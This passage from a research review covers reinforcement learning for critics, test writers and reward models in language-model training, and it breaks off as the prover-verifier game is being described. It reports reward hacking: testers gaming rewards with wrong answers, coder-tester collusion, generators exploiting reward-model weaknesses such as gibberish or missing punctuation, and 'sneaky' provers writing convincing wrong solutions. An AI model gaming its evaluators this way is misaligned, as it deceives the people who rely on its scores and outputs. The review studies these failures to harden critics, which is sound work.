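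The reward is indirect, because a good critique can fail if the generator handles it badly and a poor one can succeed by luck. Xie and colleagues first tried PPO, but its value network gave unstable estimates of critique quality, so they switched to GRPO with eight critiques per solution. Before RL, they had the model write critiques using test results as hints, such as the input on which a program had failed. They then trained the critic to produce the same critiques without the hints.

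The generator and the critic both started from Qwen2.5-Coder, an open model with 32 billion parameters. In the following results for CodeContests, a set of hard competition problems, each percentage is a share of all the problems.

| Feedback to the generator | Solved after revision | Wrong solutions fixed | Right solutions broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.9% | – | – |
| Untrained critic | 8.4% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
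| Critic after supervised training | 8.4% | 3.5% | 3.0% |
| CTRL, after RL as well | 11.8% | 4.7% | 0.9% |

Supervised training made the critic better at getting wrong solutions fixed, but it also led the generator to break more correct ones, which cancelled the gain. With RL, the generator fixed more wrong solutions and broke fewer correct ones. CTRL trained the critic on single revisions, but over five rounds of critique and revision it still raised the share of solved problems to 16.2%, without an increase in broken solutions.

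CTRL's gains were less consistent with a stronger generator. When GPT-4o wrote and revised the solutions, one critique from CTRL raised GPT-4o's score on CodeContests from 20.6% to 23.0%. On LiveCodeBench, a set of recent programming problems, a critique from CTRL raised the score from 32.3% to 33.4%, but one from the untrained Qwen model raised it to 35.4%. So a critic can help a generator stronger than the one it trained with, but on LiveCodeBench the training made its critiques less useful.

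RL also did little for the critic's verdicts. Xie and colleagues measured them by F1, which combines precision and recall, averaged over passing and failing solutions. The untrained model scored 61.2, rising to 68.6 after supervised training and 69.1 after RL. On JudgeBench, where the critic compares pairs of GPT-4o's answers, CTRL chose correctly 64.3% of the time across general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code. This is some evidence of skill outside programming, but random choice would score 50%, and the untrained model may already have had much of that skill.

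A critic rewarded for successful revisions can get the same reward whether its critique identifies the bug or leads the generator to start again with a better method. CTRL's critiques led to larger rewrites than the generator's critiques of itself, with an average similarity between old and new code of 0.31 compared with 0.48. Starting again may be the best way to solve a hard problem, but someone who wants to know what is wrong with a program needs a critic that can identify the bug.

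### Paying for the verdict first

Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Critique-RL*, studied why rewards like CTRL's leave verdicts weak. They worked on mathematics problems, where a program can check the final answer. When they rewarded the critic only for correct revisions, it became too conservative and tended to leave wrong answers alone. When they mostly rewarded it for turning wrong answers into right ones, it became too aggressive and put more correct answers at risk. In both cases, the critic got better at judging either right answers or wrong ones, but worse at judging the other group.

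Xi and colleagues' solution has two training stages. In the first, the critic earns 1 if its verdict on the original answer is right and 0 if not. In the second, it earns a reward when the revision is correct, while the verdict reward continues at a lower weight and a penalty keeps the critic close to its state at the end of the first stage. When they removed the verdict reward and the penalty from the second stage, verdict accuracy for a 3-billion-parameter critic on MATH, a set of competition problems, was 77.7% instead of 82.8%.

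With a 7-billion-parameter generator and critic, the method raised the generator's average accuracy, compared with using no critic, by 9.02 points on three benchmarks from the training domain and 5.70 points on two from outside it. A critic trained only with supervised learning raised accuracy by just under 2 points in each case, so RL accounts for most of the improvement in both.

The 5.70-point gain is the average of 9.4 points on SVAMP, a set of simple word problems much like some of the training data, and 2.0 points on TheoremQA, which covers university-level mathematics, physics, engineering and finance.

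This shift hurt the critic's verdicts more than its revisions. Xi and colleagues also had the 7-billion-parameter critic judge outputs from a stronger reasoning model. The critic's verdicts were right 93.0% of the time on competition mathematics and 51.1% on TheoremQA. When it judged outputs from a 72-billion-parameter general-purpose model, the figures were 89.2% and 46.6%.

Part of that fall comes from the change in how often the generator was right. The reasoning model solved 84.6% of the competition problems but only 21.6% of TheoremQA, so a critic that approved every answer would have had those same accuracies. A critic trained with CTRL's reward did almost the same, scoring 84.8% and 21.3%. Its verdicts on these stronger answers apparently carried almost no information, and its accuracy on the competition problems alone would not have shown this.

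The critic trained in two stages clearly did better than that. If it judged every TheoremQA answer, its 51.1% accuracy means it caught between 38% and 65% of the wrong ones, depending on how many right answers it rejected. But a critic that rejected every answer would have been 78% accurate on the same test.

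## Code writers against test writers: reinforcement learning that searches for bugs

A test gives a reader something to check, unlike a verdict such as "this program is wrong", because it can be run. It consists of an input and the output that a correct program should return. If the program returns something else, either the program or the test is wrong, and a person can often tell which by looking at one small case. Several research groups have used RL to train models to write such tests, rewarding tests that another model's code fails. In these systems, the critic is a tester and the generator is a coder.

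### What makes a test worth rewarding

Suppose a coder has to write a function that returns the largest number in a list. Its program starts with a running best of 0 and replaces that value whenever a larger number comes up. For [3, 1, 2], the program correctly returns 3. For [-5, -2], it returns 0 instead of -2, because no negative number is larger than 0.

A test that expects −2 for [-5, -2] exposes the bug. A test that expects 3 for [3, 1, 2] is correct but useless, because the faulty program passes it. If a test expects 2 for [3, 1, 2], the faulty program fails, but so does a correct one. A tester rewarded for every failure could therefore earn full reward by writing wrong expected answers, without reading the program.

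A test is sound if a correct program passes it. To check this during training, researchers run each test on a reference solution, a program they trust to be correct. *ATGEN* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2025) gives the tester one reward for a correct expected answer and another if the faulty program then fails the test. *Code-A1* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) bases half the reward on whether tests are valid and half on how often the coder fails them after any wrong expected answers are corrected. *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) first rewards every sound test and later only sound tests that a particular faulty program fails.

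The table applies these rules to the maximum function. It counts one point for each of ATGen's two main rewards, omits the additional reward for correct formatting, and covers the case where Code-A1 has no earlier failures on record.

| Test | ATGen | Code-A1 | Two-stage method, first stage | Second stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [-5, -2], expects −2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| [3, 1, 2], expects 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
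| [3, 1, 2], expects 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| [-5, -2], expects −5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, the tester has found a revealing input but given the wrong answer. Only Code-A1 gives it partial credit.

### Harder bugs for the tester

A tester trained on a fixed set of faulty programs may stop improving once it can expose most of them. ATGen replaces the programs as the tester improves:

1. The tester writes a test for a faulty program.
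2. If the test exposes the bug, GPT-4o-mini writes new solutions to the same problem.
3. The system looks for a solution that passes the tester's test but fails the problem's full set of human-written tests. If it finds one, that solution replaces the old program.

In the maximum example, a program that starts from −1,000 instead of 0 would be harder to catch. It returns the right answer for [-5, -2] and fails only on lists whose numbers are all below −1,000.

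The system selects from GPT-4o-mini's ordinary mistakes and doesn't train it to get past the tester, because Li and colleagues worried that bugs written on purpose would look artificial, a problem that also affects planted bugs. But the supply of these harder programs is limited. Their share was 17% with ten tries per program and only 24% with thirty.

Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with GRPO on 16,822 faulty programs for contest-style problems, and tested them on 911 others. Results for the 7-billion-parameter tester and its main competitors were as follows:

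| Tester | Expected answer correct | Answer correct and bug exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 26.6% | 14.4% |
| UTGen, supervised training, 7 billion | 31.8% | 16.2% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 41.2% | 23.4% |
| RL on fixed faulty programs, 7 billion | 71.6% | 34.0% |
| ATGen, with harder programs added, 7 billion | 74.4% | 37.0% |

The tester gained 23 points, about 20 of them from RL on the fixed programs. The harder programs added three points, or 27 of the 911 programs. This modestly supports the claim that a tester needs an opponent that keeps improving.

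The tester struggled to work out the correct expected answers. When Li and colleagues rewarded it for finding revealing inputs even if the expected answer was wrong, it found such inputs for 63% of programs, but only 45% of its answers were correct. The share of tests that were both correct and revealing stayed near 30%, as it did with the other rewards they tried. The answer for [-5, -2] is obvious, but working out the answer to an awkward input in a contest problem can take almost as much skill as solving the problem.

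The tests also helped in choosing among several candidate programs. With ten tests from ATGen, the chosen program was correct 35.0% of the time, compared with 30.7% for UTGen's tests and 38.3% for human-written ones.

### Collusion between coder and tester

Using one model as both coder and tester takes fewer resources than training two, but it creates an incentive for collusion. If the model is rewarded when its code passes its own tests, easy tests such as [3, 1, 2] can earn it more coding reward than it loses for weak testing. Wang and colleagues argue that such a design has to hide the code from the tester, which then writes generic tests and misses bugs specific to the program.

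Code-A1 trains separate models for the two roles. Both start from the same version of Qwen2.5-Coder, but the tester earns less when the coder passes more of its new tests, so it can safely read the coder's program. The system also keeps a "mistake book" of tests that the coder has failed on each problem. It runs these again later and drops them once the coder passes reliably. If P_old is the coder's pass rate on the recorded tests and P_new its pass rate on the new ones, the tester's reward is

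½ × (share of valid tests) + ½ × (P_old − P_new + 1)/2.

For example, if all the new tests are valid and the coder passes 80% of the old tests and 40% of the new ones, the tester earns 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.85.

In one training problem, the coder had to write a program that takes a list of numbers and finds every distinct set of three that adds up to a target. Its program passed all the tests supplied with the problem but could return the same set twice. After training, the tester wrote lists full of repeated numbers, such as [-2, 1, 1, 1, 1], which exposed the bug.

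To compare testers, Wang and colleagues multiplied the share of tests that were valid by the mutation score, the share of deliberately altered programs that the valid tests caught. The trained 3-billion-parameter tester scored 15.29, just above the 14.72 of an untrained model with 7 billion parameters. They conclude that adversarial training discovers bug-revealing patterns more effectively than a larger model does, but the components suggest something else:

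| Tester | Valid tests | Mutation score | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, 3 billion | 20.9% | 42.6% | 8.91 |
| Untrained, 7 billion | 28.7% | 51.3% | 14.72 |
| One model in both roles, 3 billion | 29.6% | 50.9% | 15.09 |
| Code-A1, 3 billion | 30.9% | 49.6% | 15.29 |

The small tester beat the larger one because more of its tests were valid, although its valid tests caught slightly fewer altered programs. The small tester beat the single-model design by only 0.2 points, measured on a tenth of a benchmark.

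Ablations with the 1.5-billion-parameter models give more support to letting the tester see the code. Hiding the code lowered the coder's average on three benchmarks from 57.0% to 55.0% and the tester's score from 7.14 to 5.59. Since the single-model design reached 55.9% with the code hidden, separate models seem to help only if the tester can read the code. Removing the mistake book lowered the coder's average to 55.8%. When the tester no longer had to predict answers, its score fell to 2.43, but the coder's average hardly changed.

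At every model size, Code-A1's coder scored 0.4 to 1.0 points higher than one trained on the tests supplied with the dataset. The starting model may matter more for the tester. A 4-billion-parameter tester from CURE, a rival system that trains one model in both roles, scored 21.30, while Code-A1's 7-billion-parameter tester scored 19.74. Wang and colleagues suggest that CURE's tester did better because it began from a model that reasons at length. The comparison does not include a single model that could see its own code while writing tests, so the study does not measure how much damage collusion would have done.

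### Soundness first, counterexamples second

Xu and colleagues use one model as both coder and tester, and still let the tester see the code. They remove the incentive to collude by scoring the coder only on the dataset's tests, so the model can't raise its coding reward by writing easy tests.

In the first stage, the tester gets a reward of 1 for a sound test that isn't copied from the problem's examples, and 0 otherwise. The second stage begins when about 75% of its tests are sound. The tester then sees a recent faulty program by the same model and gets 1 only for a sound test that this program fails. When training started with the second stage, the 1.5-billion-parameter model got almost no reward for long periods, so GRPO had little to learn from.

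After training, the model can write several solutions to a problem and a test for each, run every solution on all the tests, and keep the one that passes most. Xu and colleagues analyse this with two quantities. The soundness error α is the chance that a test has the wrong expected answer. The counterexample rate δ is the chance that a test is sound and a given wrong solution fails it, taken for the wrong solution that is hardest to catch. With N solutions, at least one of them correct, and K independent tests,

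P(a wrong solution is chosen) ≤ (N − 1) × exp(−K(δ − α)²/2).

The difference δ − α matters because the two kinds of test have opposite effects on which function scores higher. The test that expects −2 for [-5, -2] gives a correct maximum function one point more than the faulty one, but a test that expects 0 gives the faulty function the higher score. A tester that reads the faulty code might well make this mistake by copying the code's answer.

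The bound is loose at the scale of the experiments. With 16 solutions and 16 tests, δ − α must exceed about 0.58 for the bound to fall below 1 and guarantee anything. If δ − α were 0.2, it would take 286 tests to bring the bound down to 5%. The bound is useful because it shows that more tests help only when revealing tests outnumber misleading ones.

The researchers trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen models on 6,318 problems from TACO, a collection of algorithmic programming problems. They also trained versions of the smaller model on only one of the two tasks. The next table gives the share of held-out TACO problems solved by the 1.5-billion-parameter model:

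| RL training | One attempt | Best of 16, chosen with its own tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.6% | 5.8% |
| Coding only | 11.2% | 11.9% |
| Testing only | 7.9% | 15.4% |
| Both, in two stages | 12.3% | 20.5% |

Learning to write better code hardly improved the model's ability to pick out correct code. Training on tests did improve it, and joint training worked best. The second stage raised the share of problems the 7-billion-parameter model solved from 36.7% to 39.4%, with 16 attempts and a public test included in the selection.

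Xu and colleagues also tested on LiveCodeBench problems published from August 2024 onwards, after TACO had been collected. The 7-billion-parameter model solved 37.0% of these in one attempt and 48.8% when it used its own tests to choose among 32 attempts. When a reward model chose among the same attempts, the figure was 43.0%.

However, the untrained model gained more from its own tests on this benchmark, rising from 28.6% to 43.0%. The smaller model shows the same contrast. On TACO, selection added 0.2 points before training and 8.2 after, while on LiveCodeBench it added 7.6 before and 6.8 after. A better coder leaves fewer wrong choices to correct, so the smaller gain after training doesn't mean that the tester got worse. But because the gain didn't grow, the final LiveCodeBench scores are weak evidence that the improvement in testing carried over to new problems.

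Xu and colleagues checked the tester more directly by holding the coder fixed. They used the 7-billion-parameter tester to choose among solutions written by stronger outside models, and its tests improved the results more than those models' own tests did. This is the best evidence in these studies that a trained tester can find faults in code from models it did not train with.

### Tests refined against many solutions

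Another option is to improve the tests before training a coder on them. *EvolveCoder* (Ruan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) collected 64 solutions to each problem, eight from each of eight open models. A language model then read some of these solutions and their results and wrote new tests. In one procedure, it looked for cases that the existing tests had missed. In the other, it was given solutions that had behaved alike and had to write a test that at least one passed and at least one failed.

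After three rounds, the average number of tests per problem had grown from 11 to 35, and the share of solutions that passed had fallen from 43.8% to 31.2%. Wrong tests could also cause this fall, and Ruan and colleagues acknowledge that the fall alone does not prove the tests improved. They therefore used the tests to train a 4-billion-parameter coding model. Its average score on coding benchmarks rose from 44.8% to 46.6% with the initial tests and to 49.0% with the refined ones.

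This project used RL to train only the coder. The researchers had no formal guarantee that each test was sound, so they discarded tests that fewer than 10% of the solutions passed, assuming they were probably wrong. This can remove the tests that would expose an unseen failure. Suppose all 64 solutions to a find-the-maximum problem started their running maximum at 0. They would all return 0 for [-5, -2] and fail the correct test, which expects -2, so the filter would delete it. If only half of them started at 0, the wrong test that expects 0 would survive, because that half would pass it and the other half would fail.

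### A critic that names the likeliest fault

Most writing can't be tested by running it on an input, as code can. *RLAC* (2025) extends the idea beyond code by having a critic name the fault that an output is most likely to have. An outside validator then checks whether the fault is real. If it is, the critic gets a reward of 1 and the generator gets 0, and otherwise the rewards are reversed. The critic proposes a test case for code. For a biography, it flags a claim as false, and the validator checks the claim against Wikipedia. Both models learn through repeated rounds of DPO on fresh outputs.

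RLAC needed far fewer checks because it tested only the likely faults. Training on eight-sentence biographies raised the share of correct claims by an 8-billion-parameter generator from 65.3% to 88.9%, using 77,000 checks. A method that checked every claim reached 86.7% with 439,000 checks. RLAC's generator got slightly worse at first because the critic had not yet learned to find real errors. In code, RLAC ran 192,000 tests during training and achieved an average score of 56.6%, while a method that ran all the supplied tests needed 7.86 million and averaged 55.9%.

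The researchers also trained generators against a fixed critic. Over three rounds of code training, the share of the fixed critic's tests that exposed a real error fell from 42.3% to 33.9%, while the adaptive critic's share stayed above 39%. On HumanEval, a standard benchmark of 164 problems, the generator trained with the adaptive critic then solved 93.3% and the one trained with the fixed critic solved 92.1%, a difference of two problems.

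The biographies give a clearer picture of what went wrong with the fixed critic:

| Generator, 4 billion parameters | Correct claims per biography | False claims | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 19.6 | 12.1 | 61.9% |
| Trained with a fixed critic | 17.8 | 3.8 | 82.5% |
| Trained with an adaptive critic | 21.6 | 4.8 | 81.7% |

The generator paired with the fixed critic made a higher share of correct claims, partly by saying less. By the sixteenth round, about 81% of the claims that the fixed critic flagged were true, compared with about 60% for the adaptive critic. Since roughly 18% of the claims in both sets of test biographies were false, the fixed critic was probably doing little better than picking claims at random. The adaptive critic continued to find errors, although most of the claims it flagged were true.

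This supports updating a critic alongside its generator, but it does not show that the final critic would withstand a new generator trained against it. In Go, programs that had been through nine rounds of attack and defence still lost to newly trained opponents.

### How new were the bugs?

These studies differ in how far their tests of the critic went beyond the training conditions.

| System | New source of problems | New generator | New type of fault |
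|---|---|---|---|
| ATGen | No | No | Not isolated |
| Code-A1 | Yes | Partly, as the benchmark altered correct programs | Not isolated |
| Two-stage method | Yes, later problems | Yes, stronger outside models | Not isolated |
| RLAC | No separate test of the critic | No | Not isolated |

Li and colleagues drew their training and test problems from the same two collections, and GPT-4o-mini wrote the faulty programs for both, so the test examples were new but much like those in training. EvolveCoder is not in the table because it did not train a critic, although its coder improved on outside benchmarks. Some testers were probably tested on types of bug absent from their training, but no study separated these from familiar types. A direct test would remove one type of bug from training, such as those caused by a wrong starting value, and then measure how often the tester exposed bugs of that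 type.

### Dependence on a trusted answer

ATGen, Code-A1 and the two-stage method all need a reference solution during training. If the reference for the maximum function also started from 0, the tester would lose reward for expecting −2 on [-5, -2] and gain it for expecting 0, so it would learn the reference's mistake as the right answer. RLAC depends on its validator in the same way. When the researchers replaced the validator's verdicts on biographies with random ones, the share of correct claims fell to 60.7%, slightly below the untrained generator's 61.9%.

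Some systems try to learn without a reference solution. In *ACE* (2026), one model alternates between writing programs and writing test inputs with no expected outputs, and learns from how the programs behave when they run. A crash is evidence of a fault even if nobody knows the right answer, but the faulty maximum function returns a plausible number without crashing. According to *RM-RF* (2026), CURE's coder and tester learn from each other without ground-truth code. Agreement between programs can then serve as a proxy for correctness, but it can't reveal a mistake they all share.

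After training, the tester has no reference solution to check its answers against. About a quarter of ATGen's tests had a wrong expected answer, and a correct program would fail those tests. All 911 programs in its test set were faulty, so the false-alarm rate on correct programs is unknown. If that rate were also about a quarter, and one program in ten were faulty, single tests would raise about six false alarms for every bug they exposed. A developer would have to check the expected answer before changing any code, which is quick for a function that finds a maximum but can be slow for a hard problem.

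The form of the tests also limits which faults a tester can find. Wang and colleagues note that Code-A1 accepts only tests that compare a function's output with an expected value, not ones that involve changing state or reading and writing data. Such a tester could catch a path check that accepts /safedir_old, but it could not write a test for the timing fault in which another program swaps the file between the check and the opening.

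## Training against a learned critic: how reward models are fooled and how they have been hardened

A test suite can't determine whether a letter of complaint or a summary of an article is good, so developers usually train a generator for such tasks on a reward model's score. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how far this training can go before the answers get worse.

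### A large model in place of human judges

To catch the moment when quality starts to fall, researchers have to measure it again and again during training, and human ratings are too expensive for that. Gao and colleagues, at OpenAI, therefore used a model in place of people:

1. A reward model with 6 billion parameters serves as the "gold" model, and its score counts as the true quality of an answer.
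2. The gold model compares pairs of answers to the same request and marks the one it scores higher. This produces 100,000 comparisons, a tenth of which the researchers set aside for checking.
3. Smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learn to predict the gold model's choices.
4. A generator with 1.2 billion parameters trains with PPO on the score of one small model, while the gold model scores the same answers without influencing the training.

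In a second version of the experiment, called best-of-n, the generator's weights stay fixed. It writes n answers and the small model picks the one it rates highest.

One request was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With 10 answers to choose from, a reward model with 12 million parameters picked "A sponge", which it scored at 0.23 and the gold model at 0.48. With 100 answers, it picked a description of a tornado, which it scored at 0.90 and the gold model at −0.34. With 30,000, it picked an answer about potholes that both models scored highly. Results for single questions are erratic like this, and a clear pattern appears only in averages over many questions.

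### How far a generator can move before quality falls

The average gold score depends on how far the generator has moved from its starting point. KL divergence measures this distance. For each answer y to a request x, take the logarithm of its probability under the trained generator π divided by its probability under the starting model π₀, then average over the answers that the trained generator writes:

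KL(π‖π₀) = E[log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))].

If the two models are identical, every ratio is 1 and the KL is zero. A KL of 20 means that a typical answer is about e²⁰, or 485 million, times as likely as before. In a 200-word answer, raising the probability of each word by about 10% is enough to produce this change.

Gao and colleagues worked with the square root of the KL, d, because their results formed simpler curves that way. For RL, the gold score followed

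gold reward = d(a − b log d),

where the starting model's average is zero and the unit is one standard deviation of the gold scores. The constant a describes how much the generator gains at first, and b describes how quickly the reward model's errors eat into the gain.

The slope of this curve is a − b − b log d, which is zero when log d = a/b − 1. The gold reward therefore peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1), where it equals b times d. It is back to zero at d = exp(a/b), which is always e (about 2.72) times as far out as the peak. With illustrative values of a = 1 and b = 0.4, the curve runs as follows:

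| d | KL | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.45 |
| 4.48 | 20 | 1.79 (the peak) |
| 8 | 64 | 1.35 |
| 12.2 | 148 | 0 |
| 15 | 225 | −1.25 |

Meanwhile, the small reward model's score keeps rising, eventually in rough proportion to d. A developer who saw only that score would choose the generator in the last row, which is worse than the one training started from.

The formula was fitted to data rather than derived, and it can't be right very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite. Best-of-n follows a slightly different curve, d(a − b·d). Gao and colleagues chose that curve using data for up to 1,000 answers, then confirmed that it predicted the results for 60,000. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the RL formula also fits methods such as DPO, which learn from comparisons without a separate reward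 model. That paper used GPT-4's preferences to measure quality.

KL is a poor way to compare methods. Choosing the best of 1,000 answers produces a KL of about 5.9, while RL produces a much larger KL for a similar improvement. Part of the reason may be that a generator can change in ways that affect neither the gold score nor the small model's score. When Gao and colleagues plotted those two scores against each other, the two methods looked much more alike, though RL reached a somewhat higher peak.

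### What a larger critic or more data buys

Larger reward models withstood more training against them. Across the sizes tested, a hardly changed and b fell steadily as the reward model grew. Small reductions in b have large effects. In the example above, lowering b from 0.4 to 0.35 moves the peak from d = 4.5 to d = 6.4 and raises its height from 1.79 to 2.24.

More data also helped, but only above a threshold. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance at predicting the gold model's choices. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons did not change the gold score, whereas using 8,000 different comparisons changed it considerably.

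Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied the effect of data more closely, using a gold model of 70 billion parameters and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion. They raised the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold reward that each reward model could reach. This peak grew roughly in proportion to √(log M), which rises only from 2.5 to 3.6 over that range. For the smallest reward model, log M fitted almost as well, but √M and M fitted much worse. Each further gain of the same size therefore requires multiplying the data by a larger factor than the previous one did.

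Their theory also puts a limit on useful optimisation. If true quality has a standard deviation of σ, K is the KL that the generator may use, and p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given request, then

gain ≤ σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

With 100,000 comparisons and p = 0.01, the second term is about 7.6. Letting the generator move further than that can't raise the limit and risks over-optimisation, so Aouad and colleagues recommend basing the KL budget on the amount of data. The 7.6 figure would not carry over directly to a training run, because RL uses KL so inefficiently. The researchers tested their formula with best-of-n and with a reweighting of sampled answers that approximates the ideal outcome of RL, but did not train a generator. Their proof also assumes that the quality of one answer reveals nothing about the quality of another, but a real reward model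 is useful because similar answers tend to be similarly good.

Two other results from Gao and colleagues matter to developers who hope to avoid the problem without improving the critic. A generator with 6 billion parameters gained less from training than one with 1.2 billion, since it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance. This is mildly reassuring about stronger generators, although two sizes are too few to establish a trend. The usual KL penalty, which keeps a generator close to its starting model, had the same effect as stopping training early. At any given distance, the gold score was no higher with the penalty than without it. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on the settings they used.

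### Why training leads to answers the critic has never seen

Some reward model errors are harmless. Suppose the score is true quality plus random noise, both normally distributed, where quality has a variance of 1 and the noise has a variance of 0.25. An answer that scores 2 above average will then be, on average, 2 × 1/(1 + 0.25) = 1.6 above average in quality. The score overstates how good the answer is, but higher-scoring answers are still better on average, so this kind of noise can't explain why quality eventually falls.

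Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to distribution shift. The small reward model learned from comparisons between the starting generator's answers. If longer answers were nearly always better in those comparisons, the reward model learns to favour length. Training the generator then makes its answers longer until they are unlike any in the comparisons, and the reward model keeps rewarding extra length even though it no longer helps.

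Over-optimisation is therefore a failure on unseen outputs that the generator's own training produces. The Road Runner agent that waited for the coyote at the top of the screen found a way past the Blocker by a similar process. A reward model can do well on held-out comparisons and still fail in this way, because those comparisons come from the range of outputs that the generator moves away from as it trains.

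In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained generators on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, using scores from process reward models, which rate each step of a solution. The generators reached scores above 0.9, close to the maximum, while fewer than 4% of their answers were correct. Tiwari and colleagues attribute 43% of the increase in score to style. Yet when they had made small changes of style to fixed solutions, scores from the same kind of critic had hardly changed, so that test gave little warning of what would happen under RL. General-purpose language models used as judges also have weaknesses that a generator can learn to exploit, and *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) tries to predict before training which ones it will find.

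If the trouble is that the generator leaves the critic's territory, a developer can collect new comparisons there and retrain. Gao and colleagues worked out what their formula implies for this. If k successive reward models each guide the generator over a distance of d/k, and a and b stay the same, then

gold reward = d(a − b log d + b log k).

In the example, training against a single reward model leaves no gain at d = 12.2. Using two in turn, each for half the distance, would give a gold reward of 3.4. This depends on b not rising, meaning that each new reward model is as hard to fool as the last even though the generator has had more training. Gao and colleagues did not test this, and they expect the formula to fail once the steps become too short. They also warn that their generators were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, so the curves may not hold for much more capable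 generators.

### Ensembles of reward models

A cheaper precaution is to train several reward models and distrust answers on which they disagree. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) tested cautious ways of combining the scores, such as using the lowest one or subtracting a penalty for disagreement. No over-optimisation appeared with best-of-n. With PPO, these methods reduced over-optimisation compared with a single reward model, but eliminating it also required a small KL penalty. Ensembles don't help when every member overrates an answer, and reward models trained on the same comparisons are likely to share some errors.

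### Training a searcher to find overrated answers

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, used disagreement as a guide to the critic's weaknesses. Their method, Adv-RM, trains a searcher by RL to write poor answers that a reward model scores highly:

1. The searcher, a language model with 8 billion parameters, answers ordinary requests. Two reward models score each answer. R₁ is the score from the target, the model under attack, and R₂ is the score from the other.
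2. If R₁ is higher than the target's average score for ordinary answers to that request, the searcher's reward is R₁ − λR₂. Otherwise the searcher receives a much lower reward.
3. The researchers keep the answers that the target rates above average and on which the two models disagree far more than usual.
4. They pair each of these with a good ordinary answer and label the ordinary one as better. About 1,000 such pairs join the original comparisons, and a new reward model trains on all of them from scratch.
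5. The search begins again with the new reward model as its target.

The researchers tried values of 8 to 12 for λ. With λ = 10, the searcher gets a reward of 21 for an answer that the target scores at 1 and the other model at −2, and a reward of −9 for an answer that both score at 1. R₂ needs a large weight because otherwise the searcher could succeed with answers that both models score highly, as long as the target scores them higher. When the researchers gave the two scores equal weight, the success rate in their synthetic test fell from 93% to 16%.

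This procedure needs no human labels because it assumes that an answer with such strong disagreement is bad. Bukharin and colleagues checked this assumption with a gold model, as Gao and colleagues had done. The correlation between disagreement and quality was −0.70 among the searcher's answers, but almost zero (−0.05) among ordinary answers. Disagreement is a useful sign of poor quality when it is extreme, but it adds mostly noise to the training of an ordinary generator.

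They then attacked three of the best reward models on RewardBench, a standard benchmark. An attack succeeded if the target scored the searcher's answer above another answer that a judge rated better.

| Target | Success according to people | According to DeepSeek-R1 | According to Llama 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 27 billion parameters | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Llama-Nemotron, 70 billion | 83% | 71% | 24% |
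| Nemotron-4, 340 billion | 79% | 76% | 82% |

The human judgements cover only 50 pairs per method, but the differences from other methods are large. The same people judged that a generator trained well past its peak on the target's score succeeded in only 18% to 24% of cases. Its answers were often good apart from minor quirks such as too much formatting. Ordinary over-optimisation is therefore a slow way to find a reward model's worst errors, and a searcher rewarded for finding them does much better. The low figure from Llama 405B for the second target may be an error, because a language model judge can be fooled by the same answers.

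Each target reward model had a different weakness. The Skywork model gave high scores to answers that only repeated the request, Llama-Nemotron to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and Nemotron-4 to answers without punctuation. Attacks on the Skywork model transferred weakly, and attacks did not transfer at all between the two Nemotron models. A list of bad answers known to fool one reward model would therefore do little to protect another.

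After two rounds of retraining, the search no longer succeeded. In Bukharin and colleagues' experiments on real preference data, generators trained with the hardened reward model stayed better than their starting model for two to three times as many steps as those trained with the ordinary one. In the synthetic test, however, the generator's best quality rose only slightly. The main benefit of Adv-RM is a wider margin for error in deciding when to stop training, since developers without a gold model can't tell when quality peaks. Little of the improvement was visible on RewardBench, where the hardened reward model scored 84.0% and the ordinary one 83.3%. The procedure took 672 GPU-hours instead of 224.

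Adding more than about 1,000 pairs made the final generator worse. Bukharin and colleagues suspect that the searcher's answers are too alike, so a reward model trained on many of them overfits to a few tricks. The method also misses any answer that both reward models overrate. For both reasons, the fact that the search failed after two rounds is weak evidence that no weaknesses remain, as with the Go adversaries that got stuck.

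Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, note that nobody had tried standard attacks on the reward models from Adv-RM. They trained their own reward models to resist particular attacks and tested each one against others. Some attacks introduced typing errors or swapped words, some used the reward model's internal calculations to choose replacement words, and others inserted an unrelated sentence. Reward models trained to resist one kind of attack were often still vulnerable to the others.

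Training on several kinds of attack together worked better, in some cases even better than training only on the attack being tested. It also reduced reward hacking when the reward model was used to train a generator. The attacks could take up to 512 rounds of edits, and Tamber and colleagues found that allowing fewer rounds made reward models look more robust than they were. Developers who report that a critic withstood an attack should therefore also report how much effort went into the attack.

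### Helpful and sneaky provers

Adv-RM has to infer that an answer is bad from disagreement, but in school mathematics a program can compare the final answer with the answer key. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) used this check to train a verifier against wrong solutions written to convince it.

They also wanted solutions that people could follow. When they trained a model only to get the right final answer, it solved more problems, but its solutions grew longer and eventually almost unintelligible. People given 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate.

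The game has a small verifier, which scores solutions, and a larger prover, which writes them. Before each problem, a prompt assigns the prover one of two roles at random. In the helpful role, it should write a correct solution that gets a high score from the verifier, and in the sneaky role, a wrong solution that does. Both models belong to the GPT-4 family. Each round has the following steps:

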